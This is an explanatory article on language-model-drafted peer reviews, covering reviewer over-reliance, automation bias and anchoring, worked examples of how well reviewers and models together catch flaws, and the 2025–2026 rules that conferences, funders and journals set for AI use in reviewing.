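# AI-Drafted Peer Reviews: Human Oversight and the Evidence on Reviewer Over-Reliance

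## What reviewers do, where language models enter, and what over-reliance means

An AI-drafted peer review is an assessment of a scientific paper that a language model wrote and that a human reviewer can check, change or reject before submitting it. A language model is an AI system that reads and writes text, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. Conferences and journals disagree about how far reviewers may rely on these systems. One proposal is to treat the model's text only as a draft, which an expert evaluates, and to count only the expert's version as the review. Whether that works depends on what the expert does with the draft. A reviewer who lets wrong criticisms through, or who stops looking for flaws once the draft has supplied some, has delegated part of the judgement as well as the writing. Most of the direct evidence comes from machine-learning conferences in 2025 and 2026, whose procedures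 differ from those of journals and funders.

### How peer review works

Before a journal publishes a paper or a conference accepts it, other researchers in the field read the manuscript and report on whether the methods are sound, the conclusions follow and the work matters. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues point out in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* that publication decisions also feed into hiring, promotion and grants. Journal reviewers typically work unpaid and anonymously.

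In computer science, conferences review full papers and often carry as much prestige as journals. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Authors submitted full papers by 28 January and learned the decisions on 30 April. Each paper went to about four reviewers, many of them authors who had to review as a condition of submitting. An area chair oversaw each paper's reviewers, led their discussion and recommended a decision, and more senior chairs settled the final list of accepted papers.

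ICML reviewers fill in a form that asks them to summarise the paper in terms its authors should accept, describe its strengths and weaknesses in soundness, presentation, significance and originality, and score each of these four criteria from 1 to 4. They also ask the authors a few numbered questions, ideally ones whose answers could change their evaluation, and comment on limitations. They then give an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and rate their own confidence. After the authors reply, each reviewer writes a final justification.

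A journal editor invites reviewers for one paper at a time, all year round, and uses their advice to reach a decision, often after several rounds of revision. Reviewers usually write their reports as free prose. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, with reports from the journal *Nature Communications*. Human reviews were similar in length, averaging 454 words at the conference and 550 at the journal, but the journal's reports had no numerical scores. An experiment that tracks whether AI assistance changes a reviewer's score therefore can't be repeated directly at such a journal.

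Workload is the main reason the question has become pressing. ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. Over the same period, submissions to CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, rose from 3,182 to 6,730. ICML's main track produced 90,822 reviews in 2026, just over five per reviewer. Journals also have trouble recruiting reviewers. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a study of five Elsevier journals in which the share of invited reviewers who accepted fell from 43.6% in 2010 to 30.9% in 2017.

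### Five points of entry for a language model

The uses of a language model in reviewing run from light to heavy according to how much judgement passes to the machine.

The lightest use is polishing, where the reviewer writes the review and the model corrects grammar and flow. In principle, the reviewer still makes all the judgements. But Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, warn that a model can add new content while "polishing" if the reviewer also uploads the paper or forgets to ask the model to keep the content unchanged.

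The next use is help with understanding the paper, where the model explains a concept, walks through a proof or sketches the related work. The reviewer still forms the criticisms, but bases them partly on the model's reading, so a wrong explanation can mislead the reviewer even if it contains no criticism. ICML's more permissive policy for 2026 allowed reviewers to use models for polishing and for understanding the paper, but not to delegate judgement to them.

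A model can also comment on a review that a person has already finished. ICLR tried this in 2025 by emailing reviewers optional suggestions. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of these emails. The reviewer had written that ICLR might not be a suitable venue for the paper, and the tool suggested explaining which aspects of the work did not fit. In this use, the model assesses the review more than the paper, and does so after the reviewer has formed an opinion.

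Drafting goes further, because the model proposes some or all of the criticism. At one end of the range, the reviewer supplies the points and the model writes them up. Saha and colleagues simulated this case by extracting key points from human reviews and having models expand them with access to the paper. The key points averaged 163 words and the expanded reviews averaged 679. At the other end, the reviewer supplies only the paper and edits the model's draft. Both arrangements are human-in-the-loop, meaning that a person must evaluate the machine's output before it has any effect, but only if the reviewer actually does so.

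Finally, the model can write the whole review. A reviewer may submit it under their own name after barely reading it. A conference may instead issue it as a standalone AI review, labelled as machine-written, that no reviewer adopts as their own. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot in which the AAAI conference did this.

The finished text doesn't reliably show which of these happened. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) points out that the same writing pattern can come from polishing an independent assessment or from generating one with little checking. A review worded mostly by a model may express the reviewer's own judgement, and a reviewer can also retype a model's objections by hand.

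### Over-reliance and the tendencies behind it

Over-reliance means accepting machine output that is wrong, or that the person would have rejected after proper checking. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat over-reliance as a behavior and trust as a feeling. A reviewer who distrusts a model may still paste in its text to meet a deadline. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right, for instance by deleting a sound objection because a machine produced it.

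Automation bias is one of the tendencies that produce over-reliance. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes Mosier and colleagues' definition, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

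Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both. They had 120 senior medical students prescribe drugs for simulated patients, and each case contained one prescribing error. The students missed the error 49% of the time without alerts and 8% of the time with correct alerts. When the researchers set the software to flag a safe drug instead of the real error, the students missed the error 78% of the time. They also withheld the safe drug in 64% of cases, compared with 7% without alerts. The students had been told to double-check and could open a drug reference with one click.

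Expert reviewers probably know better than those students, up to a point. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, while inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. Part of each gap may reflect help from the right suggestions rather than harm from the wrong ones, but experience still reduced the effect without removing it.

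Anchoring is the pull of a first number or opinion on a later judgement. A colleague's score can cause it as well as an AI draft, and it can affect someone who accepts none of the accompanying arguments. Suppose a reviewer would have given a paper 3 on ICML's six-point scale, but first reads a draft that recommends 5. The reviewer removes every wrong point in the draft and settles on 4. The review contains none of the draft's false claims, but its score has still changed. Researchers express such a shift as the weight of advice, which is the distance the person moved divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Here it is (4 − 3) ÷ (5 − 3), or one half. The calculation requires a score from before the reviewer saw the draft, and it does not show whether moving was a mistake.

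So over-reliance describes what became of the machine's output, while automation bias and anchoring are possible explanations. Plain lack of time is another.

### A draft with ten points

An AI-drafted review might make ten points about a paper, seven right and three wrong. The wrong ones are a complaint that a baseline is missing when it is in the appendix, a misreading of an assumption in a proof, and a comment on a dataset that the paper never uses. The reviewer notices the dataset error, deletes that point and keeps the other nine.

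Over-reliance is then two out of three, because the reviewer kept two of the three wrong points. Under-reliance is zero out of seven, because the reviewer dropped none of the right points. The reviewer kept 90% of the draft, but neither rate can be worked out from that figure alone. The table compares this reviewer (A) with three others who edit the same draft.

| Reviewer | Right points kept | Wrong points kept | Share kept | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
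|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 7 | 2 of 3 | 90% | 2/3 | 0/7 |
| B | 6 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 90% | 3/3 | 1/7 |
| C | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 70% | 0/3 | 0/7 |
| D | 4 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 70% | 3/3 | 3/7 |

A and B keep the same amount of text, but B has deleted a good point and left every bad one standing. C and D both cut three points; C's edit is perfect and D's made the draft worse. The arithmetic shows why the share kept cannot separate them:

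share kept = [3 × over-reliance + 7 × (1 − under-reliance)] ÷ 10

The number on the left is observed, but the two rates on the right are unknown. Outside an experiment, the 3 and the 7 are also unknown. If all ten points had been right, deleting one would have meant under-reliance of one in ten and no over-reliance.

Both rates are necessary because a reviewer who discards the whole draft has an over-reliance of zero but an under-reliance of seven out of seven. The experiments in *Beyond Recommender* (2024) found a milder version of this trade-off, in which casting the AI as a devil's advocate lowered over-reliance and raised under-reliance. Averages that pool right and wrong advice hide such trade-offs. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. Yet participants overrode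 wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%).

A reviewer could also match reviewer A by luck. Deleting one of the ten points at random would give a three in ten chance of an exact match. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore separates how likely people are to follow advice from how well they tell different situations apart. Estimating either requires observing many decisions.

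Laboratory studies often use a narrower definition. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a person decides before seeing the advice, and over-reliance means abandoning a correct decision for a wrong suggestion. Under this definition, reviewer A's complaint about the missing baseline doesn't count as over-reliance if A would have made it anyway. The ten-point example uses the broader definition because a reviewer who starts from a draft usually hasn't recorded a prior opinion. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found both definitions in the 22 studies they reviewed, so rates from different studies are not always comparable. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, so their figures also may not apply to expert reviewers.

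Real drafts are also harder to score than ten points each marked right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that people may accept one part of a model's output and reject another, down to individual sentences, and that open-ended tasks often have no agreed right answer. A draft may pair a real weakness with an unreasonable demand. A comment such as "The contribution is incremental" may be neither clearly true nor clearly false, because reviewers agree so little. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a mean kappa of about 0.17 for journal manuscripts, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For points like that, only the second half of the definition helps, and someone has to establish what the reviewer would have concluded after proper checking. Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by planting known errors.

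Another limit of the ten-point count is that it covers only what is in the draft. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71. A reviewer who judged every point in that system's output perfectly, with no over-reliance and no under-reliance, could still miss the other 29. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had created by deleting information from the papers.

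Measuring over-reliance requires a list of flaws that the draft left out and a comparison group that never saw a draft. If the paper in the example has four such flaws, the reviewer with the draft might find one, while similar reviewers without a draft find two on average. The reviewer has missed three flaws, but only one of those misses can be attributed to the draft. Reviewers with a draft could also find more flaws than the comparison group, if a good draft frees time for a closer reading. Without the comparison group, ordinary human error would be mistaken for automation bias, and such error is common. In a 1998 experiment that Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe, journal reviewers found on average two of eight deliberately inserted weaknesses, and 16% of them found none.

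## The case for an AI draft that an expert evaluates

Supporters of having a model draft the review and an expert evaluate it make four claims: experts don't have enough time to review every submission, models find some flaws that people miss, people catch some of the errors that models make, and someone has to answer for the finished review. They conclude that the model should write the first version and the expert should decide what to keep. This conclusion also assumes that an expert who has read the draft can still see what it left out.

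### Expert time is scarce

Journals outside computer science face the same growth in submissions as the conferences. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhargava, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Management Science* received 4,710 papers in 2024 and 5,735 in 2025. The article, published in the same journal, proposes an AI review before the human ones. It uses a standard result from queueing theory to explain why a modest increase in submissions can cause long delays. If papers arrive at a rate λ and the journal can handle them at a rate μ, the expected time to a decision is 1 ÷ (μ − λ). For a journal that can handle 100 papers a month, the expected time is a tenth of a month at 90 submissions and a full month at 99, so a 10% rise in submissions makes the wait ten times longer. Real decisions take longer than either figure, but delays near full capacity should grow in the same steep way.

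Checking a draft also takes time. Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply that correcting a model's draft might take a couple of hours, whereas writing a review from scratch takes from a handful of hours to dozens. These are guesses, and the estimate for correcting a draft depends heavily on what the reviewer checks. To confirm a draft's claim that a baseline is missing, a reviewer has to search the paper and its appendix. To find a flaw the draft missed, the reviewer has to read the paper about as closely as they would without a draft. The draft clearly saves the time spent writing prose, but any larger saving probably comes from reading less, which may or may not be safe.

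Making reviewing easier could also attract more papers. Porsdam Mann and colleagues answer that the real problem is bad papers, and that AI checks could filter some of them out early. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by Liu and Tan in which overloaded reviewers judge less accurately, acceptance becomes more random, and researchers submit weak papers in the hope of getting lucky. In this model, the cycle stops only when reviews better separate strong papers from weak ones, so AI drafts that save time but make reviews less accurate would not solve the problem.

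### Models find flaws that people miss

Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. The best system found 71.6% of them, almost the same share as in Litvak's smaller test on psychology papers. Human reviewers found a smaller share in older experiments. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises one trial in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and another in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. The papers and errors differed between studies, so the figures aren't a direct comparison of people and models.

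For this argument, it matters more whether people and models find different problems. Nguyen and colleagues compared the comments of three AI systems with the official human reviews of 70 machine-learning papers. On average, seven paragraphs of a paper drew comments from both people and AI. The AI systems made about 15 comments that no person made, mostly on technical details and the validity of claims. People raised nine concerns that no AI system raised, on matters such as scope, novelty and motivation.

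Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated nearly 3,000 review comments on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They found that AI reviewers raised valid criticisms that the human reviewers had missed but also made more factual errors. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared AI and student reviews of 72 course projects in time-series statistics. The AI caught coding and inference errors that the students often overlooked, while the students were better at interpreting results and suggesting improvements to the models.

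Tests with planted errors may overstate how well models find flaws. Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to create their errors, and they acknowledge that other language models may notice such errors easily. The *Nature* study avoids this problem because the scientists judged comments on real papers. But it can't show which flaws both people and models missed, and a long list of valid technical comments may still omit the one flaw that should lead to rejection. The evidence supports the claim that models find some flaws that people miss, but it is much weaker on how important those flaws are.

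### People catch errors that models make

Porsdam Mann and colleagues consider the objection that checking a model's output takes expertise, and a reviewer with that expertise should not need the model. They reply that academics routinely evaluate work they did not produce, as when a supervisor assesses a student's experiment. The reply works because confirming a flaw is often easier than finding it. A reviewer may miss an unstated assumption in a proof, yet verify the gap within minutes once someone points it out. The reply works less well when the draft criticizes a contribution as incremental, which takes knowledge of the whole field to assess, or when it criticizes a technique the reviewer doesn't know.

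People are not reliable checkers either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports an audit of 340 statistical claims in which an AI agent and a human agreed on 86%. A third check of the disagreements found that both the agent and the human had made errors.

Reviewers who could catch an error may defer to the model instead. Porsdam Mann and colleagues call this deference perhaps the most serious concern about human oversight. They draw three partial remedies from research in other fields: training that stresses the user's accountability, showing how confident the system is, and having it supply information instead of a recommendation.

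*Fighting Fire with Fire* cites Liel and Zalmanson's finding that people often adopted wrong AI recommendations even on tasks they could do perfectly alone, partly because they felt uncomfortable disagreeing with an algorithm that an institution had endorsed. An AI review from the journal would carry that kind of endorsement. But people conformed less when they thought their decisions had serious real-world effects, and reviewers may well think theirs do.

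### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose a set of papers contains 100 flaws and a model finds 70 of them, roughly what the best systems achieved in the tests by Litvak and by Nguyen and colleagues. A reviewer who works independently misses 40% of flaws, so the reviewer misses 12 of the 30 that the model missed. Together they miss

0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, or 12%.

A reviewer who checks only the points in the draft finds none of the other 30 flaws, so the pair misses at least 30%. If the reviewer also rejects one in ten of the 70 correct points, the pair misses 37%.

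Most reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. If d is the share of the model's missed flaws that the reviewer finds, and the reviewer keeps all the valid points, then

share missed = 0.30 × (1 − d).

An independent reviewer has a d of 0.6. If reading the draft first lowers d to 0.3, the share missed rises from 12% to 21%, even though the model and the reviewer are as skilled as before. This drop is plausible because the draft seems complete and gives the reviewer a list of places to look. A reviewer who writes their own criticisms before opening the draft would keep d at 0.6 but save less time.

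The table extends the calculation to three reviewers who all see the same draft. It also includes reviewers who miss 70% of flaws on their own, which is closer to the rate in the trials with planted errors. In every case, the model misses 30% of flaws, and the reviewers' own misses are independent of one another.

| How reviewers work | One reviewer, missing 40% alone | Three reviewers, each missing 40% alone | One reviewer, missing 70% alone | Three reviewers, each missing 70% alone |
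|---|---|---|---|---|
| No draft | 40% | 6% | 70% | 34% |
| Draft plus an independent reading | 12% | 2% | 21% | 10% |
| Check only the draft's points | at least 30% | at least 30% | at least 30% | at least 30% |

A single reviewer who checks only the draft can still miss fewer flaws than the same reviewer working alone, even though the reviewer is only filtering what the model found. But three good reviewers who all check only the draft miss nearly five times as many flaws as they would without it. Three weak reviewers miss about the same number either way. How much a venue could lose from over-reliance therefore depends on how well its reviewers work without help.

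Even checkers who never see each other's work aren't fully independent, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Nguyen and colleagues ran six models in the same review system, and individual models missed between 28% and 67% of the planted errors. If the misses had been independent, fewer than 1% of the errors would have escaped all six models, but 16.7% did. Some of those may not have been real errors, since a manual audit judged only 33 of 40 planted errors clearly valid, but this could explain only part of the gap if the models also flagged some of the doubtful ones. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* similarly reports that shared errors reduced a panel of nine model judges to about two independent votes. A second model is therefore a poor substitute for a person whose blind spots differ from the first model's.

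### Someone must answer for the review

Suppose an AI draft includes a complaint that a baseline is missing, the reviewer keeps it, and the authors reply that the baseline is in the appendix. If the reviewer checked the complaint before submitting it, they will know whether the appendix resolves it and can withdraw or narrow it. Otherwise, they have to start checking now or ask the model to answer the authors as well.

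*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that a review is legitimate only if reviewers have judged for themselves that any criticism they adopt from a model is right, and know the paper well enough to defend the point unaided. Disclosing AI use doesn't show whether the reviewer understood the criticism. The *American Economic Review* expects a report to reflect the reviewer's own careful reading and evaluation, and it also requires reviewers to disclose in their cover letter any use of AI.

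A named person also gives the venue someone to hold responsible. Reviewers are usually anonymous to the authors, but the editor knows who they are and can put the authors' objections to them, ask for a better report or stop inviting them. A conference that requires authors to review can also penalise a negligent reviewer's own submissions. None of this works on a model, which has no reputation or papers to lose. A journal or a software company could accept responsibility for an AI review and compensate for its failures, but it couldn't answer the authors on the substance of their paper unless someone there had read it.

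Critics can fairly object that signing a review doesn't make a reviewer check it. A reviewer with five papers to finish in a week may take the blame for errors they had no realistic chance of finding. The evidence on accountability training cited by Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggests that responsibility does change how people treat machine advice, but it probably works better on some errors than on others. Authors will protest against a false criticism, but they have no reason to complain when a reviewer misses a real flaw. Reviewers who expect to answer for a review therefore have a reason to check the points in the draft, and perhaps to delete sound ones they can't defend, but much less reason to look for the 30 flaws the draft left out.

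### Whether the draft should come first

Even if all four claims hold, they don't show that the model should write first. In *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (2026), the reviewer first supplies an evaluative claim, and the model then expands it into text. This saves writing time and starts from the reviewer's own judgement, but makes the model much less likely to find something the reviewer missed. According to the paper, it also leaves questions of authorship, disclosure and responsibility open.

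The American Economic Association has chosen a narrower use. Rousseau (2026), in *Annual Elections and Other Announcements*, told members that the association's journals would run Refine, an AI tool for technical verification, on papers that had been invited for revision or were close to it. The journals will not use it to assess a paper's importance or to screen submissions in bulk. Authors receive the tool's comments and address only those they find useful. This leaves the checking to the authors, who know their paper better than any reviewer but also have an interest in dismissing damaging criticism.

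The most direct support for combining people and models comes from Livaudais and Iourovitski's *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*. In 2024 they had 73 raters score reviews of 100 manuscripts in physics, mathematics and machine learning from 0 to 5. Reviews by people alone scored 3.3, those by GPT-4 alone 3.1, and those by the two together 3.9. Symby, a specialised tool from the company where both researchers worked, scored 3.8 alone and 4.2 with a person. The raters judged overall quality, so their scores don't show how many wrong points the reviewers removed or how many missing flaws they added, though the argument depends on people doing both.

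### From an early demonstration to a journal workflow

Drori and Te'eni (2024) made an early version of the proposal in their opinion piece, *Human-in-the-Loop AI Reviewing*. They had GPT-4 fill in a conference review form covering contribution, soundness and presentation, and compared the results with human reviews. They concluded that AI-assisted reviewing was accurate enough to ease the burden on reviewers, "but not completely and not for all cases". The demonstration was small and used a model that is now several generations old, so it is weak evidence of what current systems can do. Given their qualification, someone still has to recognise the cases where the model's review is not good enough, and watch for the risks they name: bias, misuse and values that differ from those of the field.

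Bhargava and colleagues specify the human's tasks in more detail. Every submission to a journal would first go to an AI reviewer built for that journal. The authors could then withdraw the paper or write a response to the AI review, but could not yet revise the manuscript. Human reviewers would receive the manuscript, the AI review and the response. They would oversee the mechanical checks, concentrate on the paper's contribution and impact, and write their own reports. The AI would not recommend acceptance or rejection. Reviewers would use its review as background rather than edit it into their own, but because they read it before writing, it raises the same question about their independence as a draft would.

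*Fighting Fire with Fire* includes a mathematical model that treats a paper's quality as a single number. Each reviewer estimates that number with some random error, which shrinks as the reviewer spends more time, and the editor averages the estimates. A reviewer who has seen the AI review reports a blend of the two opinions, with a weight ω on the AI's estimate and 1 − ω on their own. The editor's expected squared error is then

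ω² × A + (1 − ω)² × H ÷ m,

where A is the variance of the AI's error, H is the variance of one reviewer's own error and m is the number of reviewers. Adding reviewers reduces the human part of the error. It does nothing to the AI part, because every reviewer has read the same AI review.

In the article's worked example, three unaided reviewers each have an error variance of 1.43, which gives the editor an error of 1.43 ÷ 3, or 0.476. The journal then drops one reviewer and divides the same total time between the other two, so each has 50% more time and their error variance falls to 1.20. The AI is less accurate than any of the reviewers, with a variance of 2. If both reviewers give it a weight of 0.2, the editor's error is 0.04 × 2 + 0.64 × 1.20 ÷ 2, or 0.463, slightly lower than with three unaided reviewers. The article proves more generally that an AI review can improve decisions even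 when it is less accurate than a human one, and that the best weight is between ignoring the AI and copying it.

With the same numbers, the two assisted reviewers have a lower error than the original three only if ω, the weight they give the AI's opinion, is between about 0.15 and 0.31. A reviewer who moves halfway towards the AI's opinion gives it a weight of 0.5, and two such reviewers have an error of 0.65, which is worse than the 0.60 they would have had without any AI. If all three reviewers stay, keep their original time and give the AI a weight of 0.2, the error falls to 0.385. The improvement in this example comes from adding another opinion, and the journal gives up part of it by using fewer reviewers.

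The model also makes assumptions that favour the workflow. It assumes that neither the AI nor the reviewers tend to score too high or too low, that the AI's errors are unrelated to the reviewers' own, and that reading the AI review doesn't bias a reviewer's private assessment of the paper. In the general model, the AI review can raise or lower how much reviewers learn from each hour, lowering it if the review distracts or misleads them. But none of the article's numerical scenarios includes such a loss, and the one above assumes no effect. In terms of the two-checker calculation, reviewers in that scenario look for flaws just as well after reading the draft, so the only harm from reading it comes from the weight they give to the AI's opinion. The model leaves out the editor's time, the time authors spend responding, and any change in the number of revision rounds.

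Bhargava and colleagues accept that reviewers might become complacent, and say that only experiments can settle how much. They also question the baseline, because reviewers already use AI privately and their errors may already be correlated in ways no editor can see. With an official AI review, a journal could withhold it from a random sample of reviewers and compare their reports with those of reviewers who saw it. The journal could then estimate ω and check whether seeing the AI review led reviewers to miss flaws that the others caught.

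## The case for keeping language models out of the reviewer's judgement

Opponents of AI drafts want reviewers to judge papers without seeing a model's assessment. Some would ban language models from reviewing. Others would let reviewers use a model to understand a paper and polish the wording of their review, but not to assess the paper.

### Two rules at one conference

In 2025, ICML banned reviewers from using language models, and in 2026 it ran two policies side by side. The conservative policy banned language models from every stage of reviewing, but excused reviewers who used one without meaning to, for instance through a search engine or a spelling checker. The permissive policy let reviewers use models "to help understand the paper and related works, and polish reviews", but prohibited "Delegation of judgement and critique of the paper to LLMs". Reviewers under the permissive policy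 therefore could not ask a model how good the paper was, what its strengths and weaknesses were, or what to ask the authors, or have it produce key points, an outline or a full review. Both policies required reviewers to read the whole body of the paper and made them responsible for everything they submitted.

The conference also published a sample workflow for the permissive policy. While reading the paper, the reviewer asks a model about mathematical concepts and related work. Then, without the model, the reviewer writes a summary, the strengths and weaknesses, an overall judgement with three main reasons, and questions for the authors. The reviewer uses the model again only to polish the text.

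The chairs gave their reasons in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025). They agreed from the start that models should not evaluate papers or write reviews. Some senior researchers told them a total ban was unrealistic, while others warned that reviews delegated to models were worse and made authors lose trust in the conference. In small surveys of past reviewers, about 70% expected to use a model for polishing, and about 40% said that losing help with writing would hamper them and might lead them to stop reviewing. The chairs allowed polishing, knowing that this would rule out some tools for detecting violations.

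Kim and colleagues report that when the choice was real, authors required the conservative policy for 29.4% of the 23,918 main-track papers and allowed either policy for the rest. Among the 16,824 reviewers who stated a preference, 16.2% preferred the conservative policy, 33.9% preferred the permissive one, and 49.9% accepted either. The 29.4% figure may understate authors' unease about models, because anyone who required the conservative policy for a paper also had to accept it as a reviewer. Still, support for a ban was lower than one of the chairs' surveys had suggested. About half of its 74 respondents would have required the ban as authors, and about 40% strongly preferred it as reviewers.

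Far more reviewers worked under the conservative policy, which banned language models, than had asked for it. It applied to 63.0% of reviewers, including those on a separate track for position papers, where nobody could use a model. Most of them had said they would accept either policy.

### Rules at other conferences, funders and publishers

CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, banned language models from every part of reviewing in 2026 for two reasons. Comments must come from the reviewer's own opinions, which also rules out text generated by a model on the reviewer's own computer. Online chatbots also collect conversations to improve their models, which would breach confidentiality. CVPR's training material still lets reviewers ask a model how implicit differentiation works, as long as they don't paste in an equation from the paper, but they may not use a model to translate their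 own review. Neither reason justifies the translation ban for someone who writes a review in Portuguese and translates it with a model on their own laptop, since the opinion is the reviewer's own and nothing leaves the machine.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, prohibits reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or formulate critiques (NIH, *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited*, 2023). Reviewers must sign an agreement not to do so. The agency can make exceptions for technology that a reviewer needs for accessibility, if the reviewer tells the official in charge first. It restated the ban in May 2026 (NIH, 2026).

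The National Science Foundation (NSF) chose a narrower rule. As quoted in the University of Rochester's *Notice to research community* (2023), it prohibits uploads to "non-approved" AI tools, which leaves room for approved ones. NSF's *Notice to Research Community* (2023) warned that the agency could not stop outside AI tools from recording and sharing what reviewers disclosed to them. Rochester advised its researchers to follow the NSF and NIH restriction for other funders too, unless they had written permission.

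Kim and colleagues found that *Nature*, *PNAS* and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) let reviewers use language models only for help with language, such as grammar and clarity. ICML's permissive policy also allows help with understanding the paper. ACM forbids reviewers to put a paper's content into a model, while *Nature* allows it if the tool is private and secure. None of the rules in the table lets a model assess the paper.

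| Rule | Manuscript in a model? | Help with understanding? | Help with wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML, conservative | No | No | Ordinary spelling and grammar checkers only |
| ICML, permissive | Yes, with privacy conditions | Yes | Yes |
| CVPR | No | General concepts only | Grammar checks of short phrases |
| NIH | No | No | No |
| ACM | No | No | Yes |
| *Nature* | Secure, non-public tools only | No | Yes |

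A venue can let reviewers use tools for help and still penalize them for delegating the review. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for conferences on language technology, permits tools that help check proofs. But it classes LLM-generated reviews as "highly irresponsible", and a reviewer can lose the right to submit in the next cycle for such a review.

### Why some reviewers did without

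In a survey by Kim and colleagues after ICML 2026, 609 reviewers who had not used a model explained why, many giving more than one reason. The most common reason was compliance with policy (61.7%). Next came a category covering independent judgement, ownership and responsibility (22.2%), then distrust of the models' abilities (21.5%). Smaller shares saw no need for a model (12.2%) or regarded peer review as a human duty (11.8%).

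People obeying a rule is weak evidence that the rule is good. Area chairs are a useful comparison because ICML gave them no specific guidance on models. Of the 82 who explained why they had not used one, 30.5% cited policy, often because they were unsure what it allowed, and 22.0% said that peer review is inherently human. Reviewers gave that second reason only a little over half as often, but the 22.0% represents just 18 area chairs. Reviewers who had a rule to cite may also have left out their other reasons.

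Better models would weaken some of these reasons more than others. One reviewer called the models' critiques "shallow, unfair", but scientists who rated AI comments on papers from *Nature* journals found valid criticisms that the human reviewers had missed. Distrust should fade if models make fewer errors. People who believe that reviewing belongs to humans would still object, however capable the models became. The concern about independence would weaken only in part, because deferring to a more accurate model does less damage but leaves the reviewer no more independent.

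The survey also asked all 1,486 respondents which uses of language models they would allow if every reviewer obeyed the rules. Editing a reviewer's text, understanding the paper and reviewing related work had the most support. Drafting parts of a review, identifying strengths and weaknesses, and assessing originality or significance had much less. The share who would have allowed no use ranged from 0.2% to 6.7% across three groups: reviewers who had used a model, reviewers who had not, and area chairs.

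Answers to a second survey question give the ban on assessment less support. In every group, at least 72.1% of respondents would let a model help assess some aspect of a paper, which is more than ICML's permissive policy allows. The options included presentation and ethical concerns as well as soundness and originality, so the result doesn't show that respondents endorse AI drafts. The sample also leans towards conscientious reviewers. Of the reviewers who answered, 41.0% had won ICML's top reviewing award, compared with 25% of all reviewers, and the survey excluded people whom ICML had caught breaking the ban.

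### An independent view of the paper

A reviewer who reads an AI draft before the paper sees the draft's list of weaknesses before forming their own, and cannot afterwards judge the paper as they would have without it. One ICML reviewer who avoided language models wanted the review to reflect "my own understanding and independent judgment". Editors also gain less from consulting several reviewers if the reviewers all start from similar drafts.

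Reviewers' choice of tools makes similar drafts likely. Among the tools that ICML reviewers named to Kim and colleagues, 53.1% were ChatGPT, 22.6% Claude and 15.3% Gemini. If reviewers chose independently in those proportions, two reviewers of the same paper would use the same product 36% of the time:

0.531² + 0.226² + 0.153² ≈ 0.36.

If four reviewers each asked a language model for a draft, the chance that at least two of them used the same product would be more than 90%. Different versions and prompts would produce different drafts, but even different models tend to miss the same errors.

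This is a good argument against reading a draft first but a weaker one for a ban, because a reviewer who has already written an assessment has an independent view on record to compare with a model's output. ICLR applies this principle by requiring reviewers to submit an initial assessment that no AI tool may write, and it treats a substantial mismatch with the final review as misrepresentation. The rule protects the first opinion, but it also makes legitimate changes of mind awkward, because a reviewer who recognises a real flaw after using a model then has to explain the mismatch.

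### What authors are owed

Some reviewers think they owe authors a peer's reading, whatever its effect on quality. One told Kim and colleagues that they hoped their own reviewers had read their papers and formed their own opinions, and felt bound to do the same for others. *AI's Latest Casualty*, a forum post about the violations at ICML, similarly argues that because authors have to stand behind their work and disclose AI assistance, reviewers owe them real intellectual effort in return. The post adds that authors can't tell whether a reviewer used a model for style or for the whole review.

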